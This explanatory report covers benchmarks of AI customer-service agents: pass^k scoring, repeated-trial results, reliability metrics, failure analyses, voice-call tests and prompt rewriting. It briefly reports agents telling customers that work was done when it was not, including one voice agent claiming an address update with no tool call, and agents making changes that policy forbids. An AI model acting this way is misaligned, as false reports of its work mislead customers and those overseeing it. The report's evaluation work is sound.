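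The agent improved much more in the domains where it had practised. On the τ²-bench versions, its retail score rose from 50.2% to 67.3% and its airline score from 23.5% to 45.4%. In telecom, where it had not practised, its score rose only from 24.8% to 28.3%. Zhao and colleagues describe this as strong generalization. A larger gain on ACEBench Agent, another test of tool use, supports their view, with the score rising from 72.5% to 82.5%. They also note that training on the 2,000 example conversations had lowered the telecom score to 19.3% before reinforcement learning raised it to 28.3%.

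Even so, the airline gain was more than six times the telecom gain, which suggests that much of what the agent learned was specific to the shop and the airline. Its retail and airline scores show how well it does after practising on those companies' tasks, while GPT-4o's 2024 scores date from before the tasks were published. The tasks have been public since June 2024, and OpenRouter warns that they may be in other models' training data. It expects this to inflate scores less than on a question-and-answer test, because an agent that has seen the solution must still carry out each step correctly.

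## Repeated trials: does an agent succeed every time?

Researchers run each task many times from the same starting records and count the successes for each one to see whether an agent fails the same tasks every time or different ones on each attempt.

### Two ways to score repeated attempts

Research on code generation already used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. For work like customer service, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed, again averaged over tasks. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

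Suppose a tester runs each task n times and the agent succeeds c times. The τ-bench paper gives these estimates:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. C(c, k) counts the picks that contain only successes, and C(n − c, k) counts those that contain only failures.

If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, for example, there are 70 ways to pick four of the eight, and 15 of those picks contain only successes. The task contributes 15/70, or 21%, to pass^4. It contributes 100% to pass@4, because only two attempts failed and any pick of four includes a success. A tester could instead raise the observed success rate to the fourth power, which gives (6/8)^4 = 32%. This shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average, because a lucky run of successes raises the result more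 than an unlucky run lowers it.

Two imaginary agents with the same average show how far apart the measures can be:

| | Success rate | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes the same 60% of tasks | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Passes every task 60% of the time | 60% | 1.7% | 99.9% |

The 1.7% is 0.6 multiplied by itself eight times, and the 99.9% is 1 − 0.4^8.

GPT-4o's retail results from 2024, a success rate of 61.2% and a pass^8 below 25%, fall between these extremes. Pass^8 would have been about 2% if failures had been purely random, and 61.2% if the same tasks had failed every time. An agent that always passed 24% of the tasks and passed each of the others about half the time would produce nearly the same figures. Other mixtures would fit too, but GPT-4o can't have been fully dependable on more than a quarter of the retail tasks, because a task that an agent always passes counts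 in full towards pass^8.

### 507 office tasks, twenty attempts each

Guy and other researchers at Microsoft and four American universities ran a larger experiment of this kind with Thinkingbox, which came out in August 2026. Its 507 tasks are set at five invented organisations: a retailer, a hotel-booking company, a car insurer, an online bank's internal IT desk, and a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. The researchers modelled the tasks on a confidential collection of real support cases and made up all the people and records. They don't claim that the tasks are a representative sample of office work.

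Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes one task in which a hotel guest wants a quiet room, away from elevators and ice machines, and gives the booking reference only when the agent asks for it. At the start, the booking's list of special requests is empty and a support ticket is open. To pass, the agent must add the preference to the booking and mark the ticket as solved with the correct resolution. It fails if it tells the guest the request is in place but leaves the list empty.

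As in τ-bench, a program grades the final records. In 30 tasks, a language model also answers a yes-or-no question about the agent's last message. In the quiet room task, the question is whether the agent mentioned that the preference is subject to availability. The other 477 tasks have no check on what the agent tells the customer.

Eighteen models made 20 attempts at every task, or 10,140 attempts each, and every attempt began with a fresh copy of the records. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, always played the customer. These are the results for five of the stronger models, including Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot:

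| Model | Success rate | Published pass^20 | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 30.62% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | 38 | 54 |

Published pass^20 figures are not all calculated the same way. With 20 attempts per task, the τ-bench paper's formula gives the share of tasks that the agent passed every time. Guy prefers to raise each task's success rate to the twentieth power, because many weak models would otherwise score zero or close to it. This shortcut counts a task with 19 successes as 36% of a pass. Kimi K3's published 17.60% is therefore higher than the share of tasks it passed every time, which is 68 out of 507, or 13.4%. Claude Opus 5's published 47.53% equals 241 out of 507, so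 the gap between the two models is 34.1 percentage points when both are measured by tasks passed every time, compared with 29.9 in the published figures. GPT-5.4 has two published scores for the same 128 tasks, 25.25% from Microsoft and 30.62% in the revised paper.

The researchers also count technical errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as failures by the agent. In a sample of 9,157 conversations that they drew for a different check, 63 (about 0.7%) ended in a technical error. Errors this rare barely change an average success rate, but if they occur at random, even a perfect agent would pass all 20 attempts on only about 87% of tasks, because the rest would have at least one error. Technical errors may therefore explain part of the fall in success from one attempt to 20.

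### Failures that recur and failures that come and go

Claude Opus 5 got the same result in all 20 attempts on 347 of the 507 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on only 99. The models differed mainly in how many tasks had mixed results, 160 for Opus 5 and 408 for Kimi K3. Their success rates on those tasks were similar, about 60% for Opus 5 and 55% for Kimi K3.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 make an even better comparison, because their averages are less than one point apart and an ordinary leaderboard would show them as nearly equal. GPT-6 Astra passed 231 tasks every time and 147 never, while Kimi K3 passed 68 every time and 31 never. Most of GPT-6 Astra's failures were on tasks it never passed, while most of Kimi K3's were on tasks it passed in other trials.

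Even Kimi K3's failures are not pure chance, because some tasks were clearly easier for it than others. It succeeded 20 times in a row on 68 tasks. If its chance of success had been 57.37% on every task, the probability of 20 straight successes on any one task would have been about 1 in 67,000.

Faulty tasks may account for some of the 106 tasks that Claude Opus 5 never passed, but they can't explain most of them. Across the whole test, Kimi K3 passed all but 31 tasks at least once, so at least 75 of the 106 are possible. Opus 5 probably makes the same mistake each time, such as misreading a rule in the same way. A retry won't fix a mistake like that, but a clearer policy or a change to the tools might. When an agent fails a task only some of the time, a retry has a good chance of success, and a developer would look for ways to make the agent check its work.

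Guy also sorts the failed attempts into four categories, but these do little to explain why a failure recurs. In 96.4% of Claude Opus 5's failures, the agent hit a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup and did not recover from it. The researchers check for these tool problems first, so an attempt that also made a wrong change to the records counts only as a tool problem.

Failures are easier for a company to manage when the same requests fail every time, but only if it can recognise those requests in advance. The researchers ran each task 20 times, so they know which ones Opus 5 failed every time. A company has to judge a new request by its type, which is a rough guide when the types are broad. Opus 5 passed 80.71% of attempts in retail and 49.95% in travel, so not using it for travel requests would also give up a lot of work that it does correctly.

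### How far a score can be off by chance

The tasks in a benchmark are a small sample of the requests a company might receive, and a different sample would give a different score. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a success rate p on n tasks with one attempt each. A score of 35% on 50 tasks, roughly GPT-4o's airline result in 2024, has a standard error of √(0.35 × 0.65/50) = 0.067, or about 7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 22% to 48%.

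More attempts at the same tasks reduce this error only in part. Guy divides the variance of the average into two components:

variance = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task) / number of tasks

The variance within a task comes from chance and shrinks in proportion to the number of attempts, while the variance between tasks comes from differences in difficulty, which more attempts don't affect. If the two imaginary agents that average 60% each try 50 tasks once, both scores have a standard error of 6.9 points. After 20 attempts per task, the error falls to 1.5 points for the agent with scattered failures. It stays at 6.9 for the agent that always passes the same tasks, because further attempts only repeat the first result.

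The Thinkingbox results follow this pattern. With one attempt per task, the formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points for Kimi K3 and 2.1 for Claude Opus 5. With all 20 attempts, the published standard errors are 1.55 and 1.91 points. The extra attempts reduce the standard error less for Opus 5 because its failures are more concentrated in particular tasks.

Repeated trials can reveal differences in consistency between agents with similar average success rates. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 differ by about one point in success rate, well within the margin of error. But Opus 5 passed 241 tasks every time, while GPT-5.4 passed only 128. Sampling error can't plausibly explain that gap of 22 percentage points.

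### What Princeton measures besides repeatability

Repeating a task under the same conditions tests only one part of what engineers usually mean by reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which first appeared in February 2026, borrows a broader definition from aviation, nuclear power and car safety. The researchers, all at Princeton, tested their 15 models on the 26 sound airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that involve searching the web and working with files. Their twelve metrics belong to four dimensions:

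| Dimension | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use the same kinds of actions, follow the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats change or someone rephrases the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it succeeds, and a score that combines the two |
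| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

To measure consistency, the protocol runs each task five times, with the agent's randomness set to the minimum where the provider allows it. The paper acknowledges that this setting may overestimate the reliability of agents that need some randomness to do their best work. A task's consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five.

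An earlier formula mistakenly gave 0 to every task with mixed results. Four readers independently reported the error, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, and the final version of the paper corrects it. The new formula still tends to give scores that are too high when there are few attempts. An agent that passes every task half the time ought to get 0, but over five attempts it would average 0.2, because a few attempts often have similar results by chance. The researchers accept this because they want to describe the runs they observed rather than estimate what would happen in many more.

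In the robustness tests, tools failed at random 20% of the time, the names and formats in the tools' data changed, and GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction. The score is the success rate under these conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. Most models performed well despite broken tools and changed formats, but some did noticeably worse when the instructions were simply rephrased.

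To measure predictability, the researchers had each agent rate its confidence after finishing a task. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Calibration alone doesn't help a company find the failures, because an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks could report 80% confidence on every one and be perfectly calibrated. The researchers therefore also measured discrimination, which is how often the agent was more confident about the success across all pairs of one success and one failure. Calibration has improved in recent models, while discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA.

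A language model judges safety by reading the whole conversation. On the airline tasks, it looks for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and customers who persuade the agent to break policy. Wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation. In the final results, GPT-5.5 committed one of these violations in about 6% of its airline attempts.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The researchers report safety separately, because an average could hide catastrophic damage by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

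### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

The Princeton researchers find large gains in accuracy over 24 months of model releases, but only small gains in reliability. On their dashboard, which combines τ-bench and GAIA, success rates range from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

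Three models show the trend on the airline tasks. The scores come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*:

| | Success rate | Overall reliability | Consistent outcomes | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.70 | 0.761 | 0.380 | 0.979 |
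| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.81 | 0.795 | 0.695 | 0.922 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.829 | 0.844 | 0.973 |

Claude 3 Haiku, one of the oldest models in the set, fails about four attempts in five, yet its outcomes are almost as consistent as GPT-5.5's. The formula scores consistent failure the same as consistent success. This makes sense given the researchers' aim of separating reliability from capability, but a customer wouldn't call an agent that consistently fails reliable.

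It's possible to work out roughly how many tasks are behind these scores. They fit three attempts at each of the 26 tasks, rather than the five in the paper's protocol. GPT-5.5's 79.5%, for example, is 62 successes in 78 attempts. On that reading, the models compare as follows:

| | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks passed all three times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7 | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 12 or 13 |
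| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 18 or 19 |

The number of tasks with mixed results hardly changed, and with only 26 tasks, a difference of one or two means little. But pass^3, the share of tasks that the agent passed every time, rose about as much as accuracy did, from at most 12% to about 70%. GPT-5.5 always passes most of the tasks that Claude 3 Haiku always failed.

I therefore think that whether reliability lags behind accuracy depends heavily on what reliability means. It does lag if reliability means behaving the same way each time, whether well or badly, but not on these airline tasks if it means succeeding each time. Pass^k measures repeated success, which is also what a company needs from an agent that works alone.

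The overall score has a related problem, because predictability, which accounts for more than four-fifths of the gain from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, depends partly on accuracy. Predictability is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that always reported complete confidence would therefore get a predictability score equal to its success rate, and it could raise that score by passing more tasks without getting any better at predicting its failures.

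The researchers' warning is better supported on open-ended work. On Princeton's *Agent* page, GPT-5.5 has a consistency score of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on the airline tasks. The researchers suggest that customer service is more structured, which may make consistent behaviour easier, but the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and harness.

### When someone can catch the errors

Pass^k can seem too strict, because no customer needs an agent to succeed 20 times in a row. A company that handles 1,000 requests at a 60% success rate will have about 400 failures, whether they are spread across all tasks or concentrated in some. The score also depends heavily on k. An agent with a 99% chance of passing each task has a pass^20 of 82% and a pass^100 of 37%. Testers have used values of k from 4, on τ-Banking, to 20, on Thinkingbox, and scores for different values aren't comparable.

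If someone checks the work before it takes effect, pass@k can be the better guide. Yao and colleagues accept it for code, where automated tests can identify a working program. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* extends the point to coding assistants, which have spread widely despite uneven reliability because a person reviews their output. A perfect checker would reverse the ranking of two models in Thinkingbox. Kimi K3 passed 93.89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 79.09% for Claude Opus 5, so a company that could recognise every failure and try again would do better with Kimi K3.

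Failures are difficult to recognise because many look complete. Guy examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed at least one record and ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error, so a supervisor who relied on those signs would have approved them.

Asking the agent how confident it is doesn't reliably identify failures either. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5's discrimination score on the airline tasks is 0.72. This means that if one successful and one failed attempt were picked at random, the agent would have been more confident about the successful one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those confidence ratings could help staff decide which cases to check first, but staff who relied on them would still miss many failures.

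A retry also can't undo what the agent has already done. In 43% of the failed Thinkingbox attempts, the final records contained something that shouldn't have been there. The benchmark restores the original records before the next attempt, but a real agent would have to start from the damaged ones, perhaps after sending a refund to the wrong customer. Pass@20 is therefore an optimistic estimate of what retries would achieve in live service. Yao and colleagues left out methods in which an agent reflects on a failed attempt and tries again, because a real agent has only one chance to serve the customer.

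A company can add the missing check by having staff approve every change before the agent makes it. Mistakes then waste time rather than money, but staff must also review all the correct changes, which uses up much of the labour the agent was supposed to save. Without that check, Claude Opus 5 is the safer of the two. It fails less often on average, and more of its failures are on tasks it always gets wrong, which a trial could help identify.

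## Controlled comparisons: why agents fail

To find out which part of a job an agent gets wrong, researchers read failed conversations and run controlled comparisons, in which they change the rulebook, the customer's role or the form in which the agent receives the request. Repeated trials can show that an agent keeps failing the same task, but not where in the task it goes wrong.

### Forty failed conversations

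Yao and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt each of the 115 retail tasks once, and then read the 40 conversations that failed. They blamed four on the customer's script and 36 on the agent. Their percentages for those 36 correspond to these counts:

| Kind of failure | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong details in a tool call, or wrong or missing information for the customer | 20 | about 55% |
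| Wrong decision under the rules | 9 | 25% |
| Request only partly completed | 7 | 19% |

The lamp exchange mentioned earlier belongs to the largest group. The customer, Mei Kovacs, has a desk lamp of medium brightness and wants a dimmer one, preferably with an AC adapter. Of the shop's twelve lamps, three have low brightness, and only one of those has an adapter. GPT-4o read the whole list and offered her two lamps as matches, the right one and a black one of medium brightness. She chose the black one, so she exchanged her lamp for one just as bright. The agent used the right tool on the right order but got one item number wrong. The simulated customer also made a mistake, because the agent's message gave the brightness of both lamps.

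Other failures in this group involved a wrong total price or a tracking number the customer asked for but never got. Weaker models also made cruder mistakes. GPT-3.5-turbo made about two tool calls per task with customer, product or order numbers that didn't exist, compared with about one every two tasks for GPT-4o.

The second kind of failure affected a customer named Yusuf Rossi, who wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The shop allows one exchange per order, so its policy requires the agent to list all the items before calling the exchange tool. Yusuf asked for "a couple of exchanges" and described the keyboard first. The agent found a replacement, got his approval and exchanged the keyboard alone, which changed the order's status. When it later tried to exchange the thermostat, the tool returned an error. The agent then transferred Yusuf to a human, with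 a note that wrongly described the order as still "delivered".

GPT-4o applied this rule in the lamp conversation, where it warned Mei Kovacs that she could make only one exchange and asked whether she wanted to decide about a second item first. With the same policy in its instructions, it overlooked the rule for another customer. This inconsistency fits the mixed results that GPT-4o produced in repeated trials.

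The third kind of failure is harder to blame on the agent. Mei Patel, a simulated customer, had typed her house number as 443 instead of 445 in her profile and two orders. Her script told her to have everything checked and corrected, and then to swap a jigsaw for an easier one. The agent opened both orders, and both showed number 443. It corrected the profile and the jigsaw order and made the swap, but left the wrong address on the other order. Patel had mentioned only the jigsaw order, and her script describes her memory as not too good. Yao and colleagues expect an agent to be more thorough than its customer. That is a reasonable standard for good service, though a human clerk might well have made the same mistake.

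These categories describe what each mistake looked like, not what caused it. Mishra and colleagues make this criticism and, after reading more GPT-4o conversations, say they think that as a conversation grows longer, the agent loses track of the customer's first request and of rules it read at the start. Testing this explanation requires changing the agent's input, not just reading transcripts.

### Removing the rulebook

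The simplest change is to delete the policy from the agent's instructions. Yao and colleagues did this with two models:

| Success rate | Retail, with policy | Retail, without | Airline, with policy | Airline, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 56.8% | 33.2% | 10.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 20.0% | 14.5% | 10.8% | 9.6% |

In retail, GPT-4o lost only 4.4 points. Yao and colleagues conclude that it succeeded there mostly through common sense and intuitive use of the tools, and that it may not have made full use of the policy. If so, a retail score of 61% is weak evidence that an agent can follow unfamiliar rules.

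Deleting the policy didn't remove all the rules, because the agent also reads a description of each tool. The exchange tool's description includes the rules that an agent can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, and that it must explain the details and get an explicit "yes". The tools also reject some forbidden actions. An agent without the retail policy therefore still had several of the policy's most important rules, so the 4.4 points probably understate how much all the rules together contributed.

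The airline result is clearer. Nobody can guess how many free bags a silver member gets in economy, and the airline's tools don't check the rules on cancellations. Without the policy, GPT-4o lost 22.4 points, about two thirds of its score, and did no better than GPT-3.5-turbo did with the policy. GPT-4o must therefore have been using the rules in many of its successful attempts. GPT-3.5-turbo lost only 1.2 points without the policy, which suggests it could hardly use the airline's rules even when it had them.

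GPT-4o's 10.8% is also far below the silent agent's 38% in this domain, so GPT-4o must have made changes it should have refused. Without a rulebook, it apparently gave customers what they asked for.

Newer models appear to follow the airline's rules much better. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the revised tasks of τ²-bench, GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, scored 76% in retail and 53% in airline, while GPT-5 scored 81% and 83%. The gap between retail, where common sense helps, and airline, where the rules are arbitrary, has closed. A model could hardly pass 83% of the airline tasks without knowing the policy, although it may have learned some of it in training. Testing a current model with the policy deleted from its instructions would show how much it remembers.

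### Requests that need several changes

GPT-4o's success rate in retail also fell as the number of write actions in the answer key rose. This would happen even if no single action were difficult, because each one adds a chance of error. An agent that gets each action right 90% of the time would complete a task with four, like Mei Patel's, only 66% of the time.

Hand-written tasks can't show that the number of changes is the whole cause, because requests with many changes may also be longer or more confusing. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, instead studied individual actions in records of agents working on τ-bench and on the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified. They separated the actions that change something from those that only look something up. They searched for the earliest action at which a failed attempt departed from a successful course, and used logistic regression,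 a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how much each departure mattered.

Each additional error in a write action cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and up to 96% on retail tasks. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an agent that would succeed 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1. A 92% cut reduces those odds to 0.32 to 1, a success rate of about 24%. A 96% cut reduces the success rate to about 14%.

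The regression reflects τ-bench's grading rule as well as the agent's behavior. Almost any wrong change left in the database is a failure by definition, while a needless lookup doesn't affect the grade. The result is still useful in practice, because a wrong change also usually costs a real company far more than a needless lookup.

Wrong changes remain common among 2026 models, as the failed Thinkingbox attempts show.

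### Guiding a customer through a repair

In the original τ-bench, the customer can only talk, but a caller to technical support also has to do things, such as restarting a phone or changing a setting. τ²-bench (Barres et al.) added this kind of work in its telecom domain.

Customers in this domain report that their phone has no service, has no mobile data or can't send picture messages. A second database represents the phone, and the simulated customer has 30 tools for reading and changing it. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records. For example, the agent can turn on roaming for a customer's line, but it has to ask the customer to switch off airplane mode. When the agent asks what the status bar shows, the model playing the customer calls a tool and reports the result, so it has less opportunity to make up an answer.

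The researchers built the tasks from small faults. Each fault has a function that creates it, such as turning on airplane mode, one or more tool calls that repair it, and a test of the final state, such as whether the phone has service. A program combines compatible faults into larger tasks and checks that the full set of repairs solves each task and that an incomplete set doesn't. This produced 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them, with two to nine faults each. Grading checks only whether the phone works at the end, so the agent can fix it in any way that works.

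Because the phone is a program, the researchers could also take the customer away. They compared three versions of the same tasks:

- In the normal version, the agent has to guide the customer.
- In the version without a customer, the agent gets a ticket that describes the problem and what counts as solving it, and operates the phone itself.
- In the version with a plan, the agent guides the customer but already has the full list of correct tool calls.

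GPT-4.1 succeeded on 34% of the normal tasks, which involve a customer, 18 points below its score when working alone. o4-mini succeeded on 42%, a loss of 25 points. Barres and colleagues conclude that communication and coordination are critical bottlenecks, more so than pure reasoning, but their numbers only partly support this. GPT-4.1 failed about 48% of the tasks even when working alone, so most of its failures didn't depend on having a customer. The case is stronger for o4-mini, which failed about 33% alone and 58% with a customer.

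The comparison also changes more than one thing. The ticket tells the agent what the problem is and when it is solved, which the agent otherwise has to find out by asking. The simulated customer also makes mistakes. People checked 50 telecom conversations and found three in which the customer's error made the task impossible. Errors at that rate could explain only a minor part of an 18-point loss.

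Giving the agent the plan raised both models' scores, o4-mini's more than GPT-4.1's, so working out what to do was also an obstacle. Sierra's later banking test includes a similar comparison in which the agent receives the right documents. A more detailed policy, with a step-by-step workflow for each type of problem, helped slightly in the first two versions but lowered scores in the version with a plan, perhaps because the agent then had to reconcile two sets of directions.

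Task length mattered at least as much as having to work with a customer. With a customer, both models' success rates fell close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. Working alone raised their success rates by 30 to 40 percentage points on short tasks, but by less than 20 on long ones. The telecom tasks give better evidence about length than the retail tasks do, because a program assembled the long ones from the same parts as the short ones. The comparison is still imperfect because length also varies with the type of problem. Picture-message problems need six actions on average, while lost-service problems need only about two.

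The customer's manner also affected how well agents did. Some scripts describe a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with phones, and others describe a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered and interrupts with anxious questions. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. When the script didn't describe the customer, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

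Several leading models now pass nearly all the telecom tasks in the normal version, so having to guide this simulated customer no longer lowers their scores much. This may not hold with a customer who misreads the screen or hangs up.

### The same tasks by telephone

Many customers call instead of typing. Ray and colleagues, most of them also at Sierra, converted the 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks of τ²-bench into live phone calls and published the results in March 2026. GPT-4.1 writes the customer's lines, and a speech program reads them aloud in one of seven voices. Customer and agent exchange audio in fifth-of-a-second slices, so either can speak while the other is talking. Grading is the same as in the text version, except that a language model checks whether the agent gave the required information, because a spoken amount won't match an exact string of characters.

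The "clean" calls have American accents, no background noise and no interruptions. The "realistic" calls add other accents, street noise, a poor connection, coughs, interruptions and remarks to other people in the room.

| Success rate | Text | Clean calls | Realistic calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85% | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 54% | | |
| xAI's voice agent | | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI's voice model | | 49% | 35% |
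| Google's voice model | | 31% | 26% |

Ray and colleagues emphasise the gap of 34 to 54 points between GPT-5 in text and the voice models on clean calls. This comparison changes the model as well as the medium. GPT-5 can reason silently for as long as it needs before each reply, while a voice model has to answer within about a second. GPT-4.1 is a closer match because it doesn't reason before replying. OpenAI's voice model scored 71% in retail, 48% in airline and 28% in telecom on clean calls, and GPT-4.1 scored 76%, 53% and 34% in text, which is five or six points higher in each domain. Most of the gap between GPT-5 and OpenAI's voice model may therefore come from the missing reasoning, and only a little from speech.

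The comparison between clean and realistic calls is sounder, because each voice model faces the same tasks under both conditions. Google's model lost about 5 points, and the other two lost 12 to 14. In retail, the researchers also added each kind of difficulty separately:

| Retail success rate | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| With noise and a poor connection | 40% | 67% | 46% |
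| With other accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| With interruptions and side remarks | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| With everything | 30% | 45% | 39% |

With 114 retail tasks, a single score near 50% has a standard error of almost 5 points, so the small changes in this table are weak evidence of a real difference. xAI's apparent gain from interruptions is probably due to chance. Its 18-point loss with other accents is much less likely to be, and if real, it would mean that some callers get far worse service than others. But the accents came from synthetic voices, and Ray and colleagues treat the finding as indicative only.

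Two people independently labelled the causes of failure in 91 calls. They chose tasks on which the difficulty of speech should stand out. In the first group of 43 calls, two text models had passed the task, but most of the voice models failed it on clean calls. In the second group of 48, most voice models passed the clean version but failed the realistic one. The reviewers blamed the agent for 79% of the failures in the first group and 90% in the second, and the simulated customer for the rest.

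The agents made at least as many errors of logic as of transcription, with 13 and 10 in the first group and 16 of each in the second. The most common obstacle was the identity check at the start of the call. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the customer spelled them out, and they could do nothing else until they had confirmed the customer's identity. This step is easy in a text conversation, so a change of medium can make a minor part of a task decide the result. Some agents also reported work they hadn't done. One told a customer that it had updated a shipping address when it hadn't made any tool call.

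None of the three models was good at both the task and the conversation. OpenAI's model answered every time it should have, but it also responded to almost every cough and "hold on" that it should have ignored. xAI's interrupted callers in most of their turns, and Google's failed to respond to almost a third of callers' turns. The models came out between December 2025 and February 2026, so these results are much more recent than the 2024 text scores. Voice agents now perform roughly as well as text agents did before reasoning models.

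### A request that arrives in pieces

τ-bench customers reveal what they want gradually, and Yusuf Rossi's second exchange failed partly for that reason. τ-bench has no version in which the customer states everything at once, so its scores can't show how much this costs. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured the effect directly on other kinds of work. They gave 15 language models six types of task in which the model has to produce an answer. In one condition the model received the full instructions in a single message, and in the other a simulated user supplied them over several turns.

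Every leading model they tested did significantly worse when the instructions came in pieces. The average drop was 39% according to the paper's abstract, and 35% according to a figure on its first page. The researchers attribute the drop to some loss of ability and a large loss of reliability. The models could often still find a good answer, but much less dependably. Models that took a wrong turn early in the conversation tended not to recover.

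*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, February 2026) accepts that the drop exists but disputes the cause. It attributes the drop to a mismatch between what the user means and what the model takes the user to want, rather than to a lack of ability. It reports that a method designed to close this gap significantly reduces the drop across a range of models. If stating the user's intention more clearly restores much of the performance, the model was already able to do the task. The customer's request fails whatever the cause, but a developer would then do better to work on how the agent interprets requests than to wait for a more capable model.

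Leading models can't still be losing this much in customer service. An agent that scored 100% with complete instructions would score 61% if it lost 39% of its performance in conversation. Leading models now score well above that on airline and telecom tasks, although customers there still reveal their problems over many turns. These scores don't show whether the same models still lose ground on the six tasks in the 2025 experiment, where they have no written policy on what to ask.

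### Rewriting what the agent reads

Mishra and colleagues, who suspected that agents forget requests and rules in long conversations, tested the idea with a system called IRMA. It leaves the agent's model unchanged and rewrites each customer message before the agent reads it. The rewritten message contains three additions:

- The customer's earlier messages, so that the first request stays in view.
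- A short checklist of the rules relevant to the request, which a second language model picks out of the policy.
- A short list of suitable tools with a one-line explanation of each, which another model supplies.

The agent's instructions also tell it to ask follow-up questions before it calls a tool with incomplete information.

The IRMA study ran all the original retail and airline tasks five times, using GPT-4o. It compared IRMA with the ordinary tool-calling harness, ReAct, and a self-reflection method in which a second model reviews each tool call before it takes effect.

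| | Retail success rate | Retail pass^5 | Airline success rate | Airline pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calling | 60.5% | 26.1% | 42.4% | 20.0% |
| ReAct | 51.8% | 22.6% | 39.6% | 18.0% |
| Self-reflection | 51.1% | 18.3% | 44.8% | 20.0% |
| IRMA | 58.3% | 37.4% | 45.2% | 30.0% |

On single attempts, IRMA was slightly worse than ordinary tool calling in retail and slightly better in airline. (Another table in the paper gives IRMA's airline score as 47.2%.) Its main advantage was consistency. GPT-4o passed 58 of the 165 tasks in all five attempts with IRMA, compared with 40 with ordinary tool calling. The paper's headline gains in pass^5, such as 12.7 points over ordinary tool calling, are larger than those in this table because they exclude tasks the researchers judged faulty. On all tasks, with the two domains weighted equally, the gain is 10.7 points.

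This supports the idea that forgetting caused some of the scattered failures. GPT-4o could already do these tasks some of the time, and reminders made its successes more consistent without raising its average success rate much. Even with reminders, it still failed at least once in five attempts on about two thirds of the tasks.

Further tests on the airline tasks tried IRMA's three additions separately and in combination. Each addition alone gave a pass^5 between 10% and 16%, below the ordinary harness's 20%. The customer's earlier messages and the rule checklist together gave 22%, and all three additions gave 30%. With only 50 tasks, a difference of two points is a single task, so the order of the weaker combinations is uncertain.

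The instruction to ask questions first also mattered. Replacing it with the standard ReAct instruction, while keeping all three additions, lowered the success rate from 45.2% to 40.0% and pass^5 from 30% to 22%. This small, direct test of the problem that Yusuf Rossi met shows that an agent does better if it finds out the whole request before it acts.

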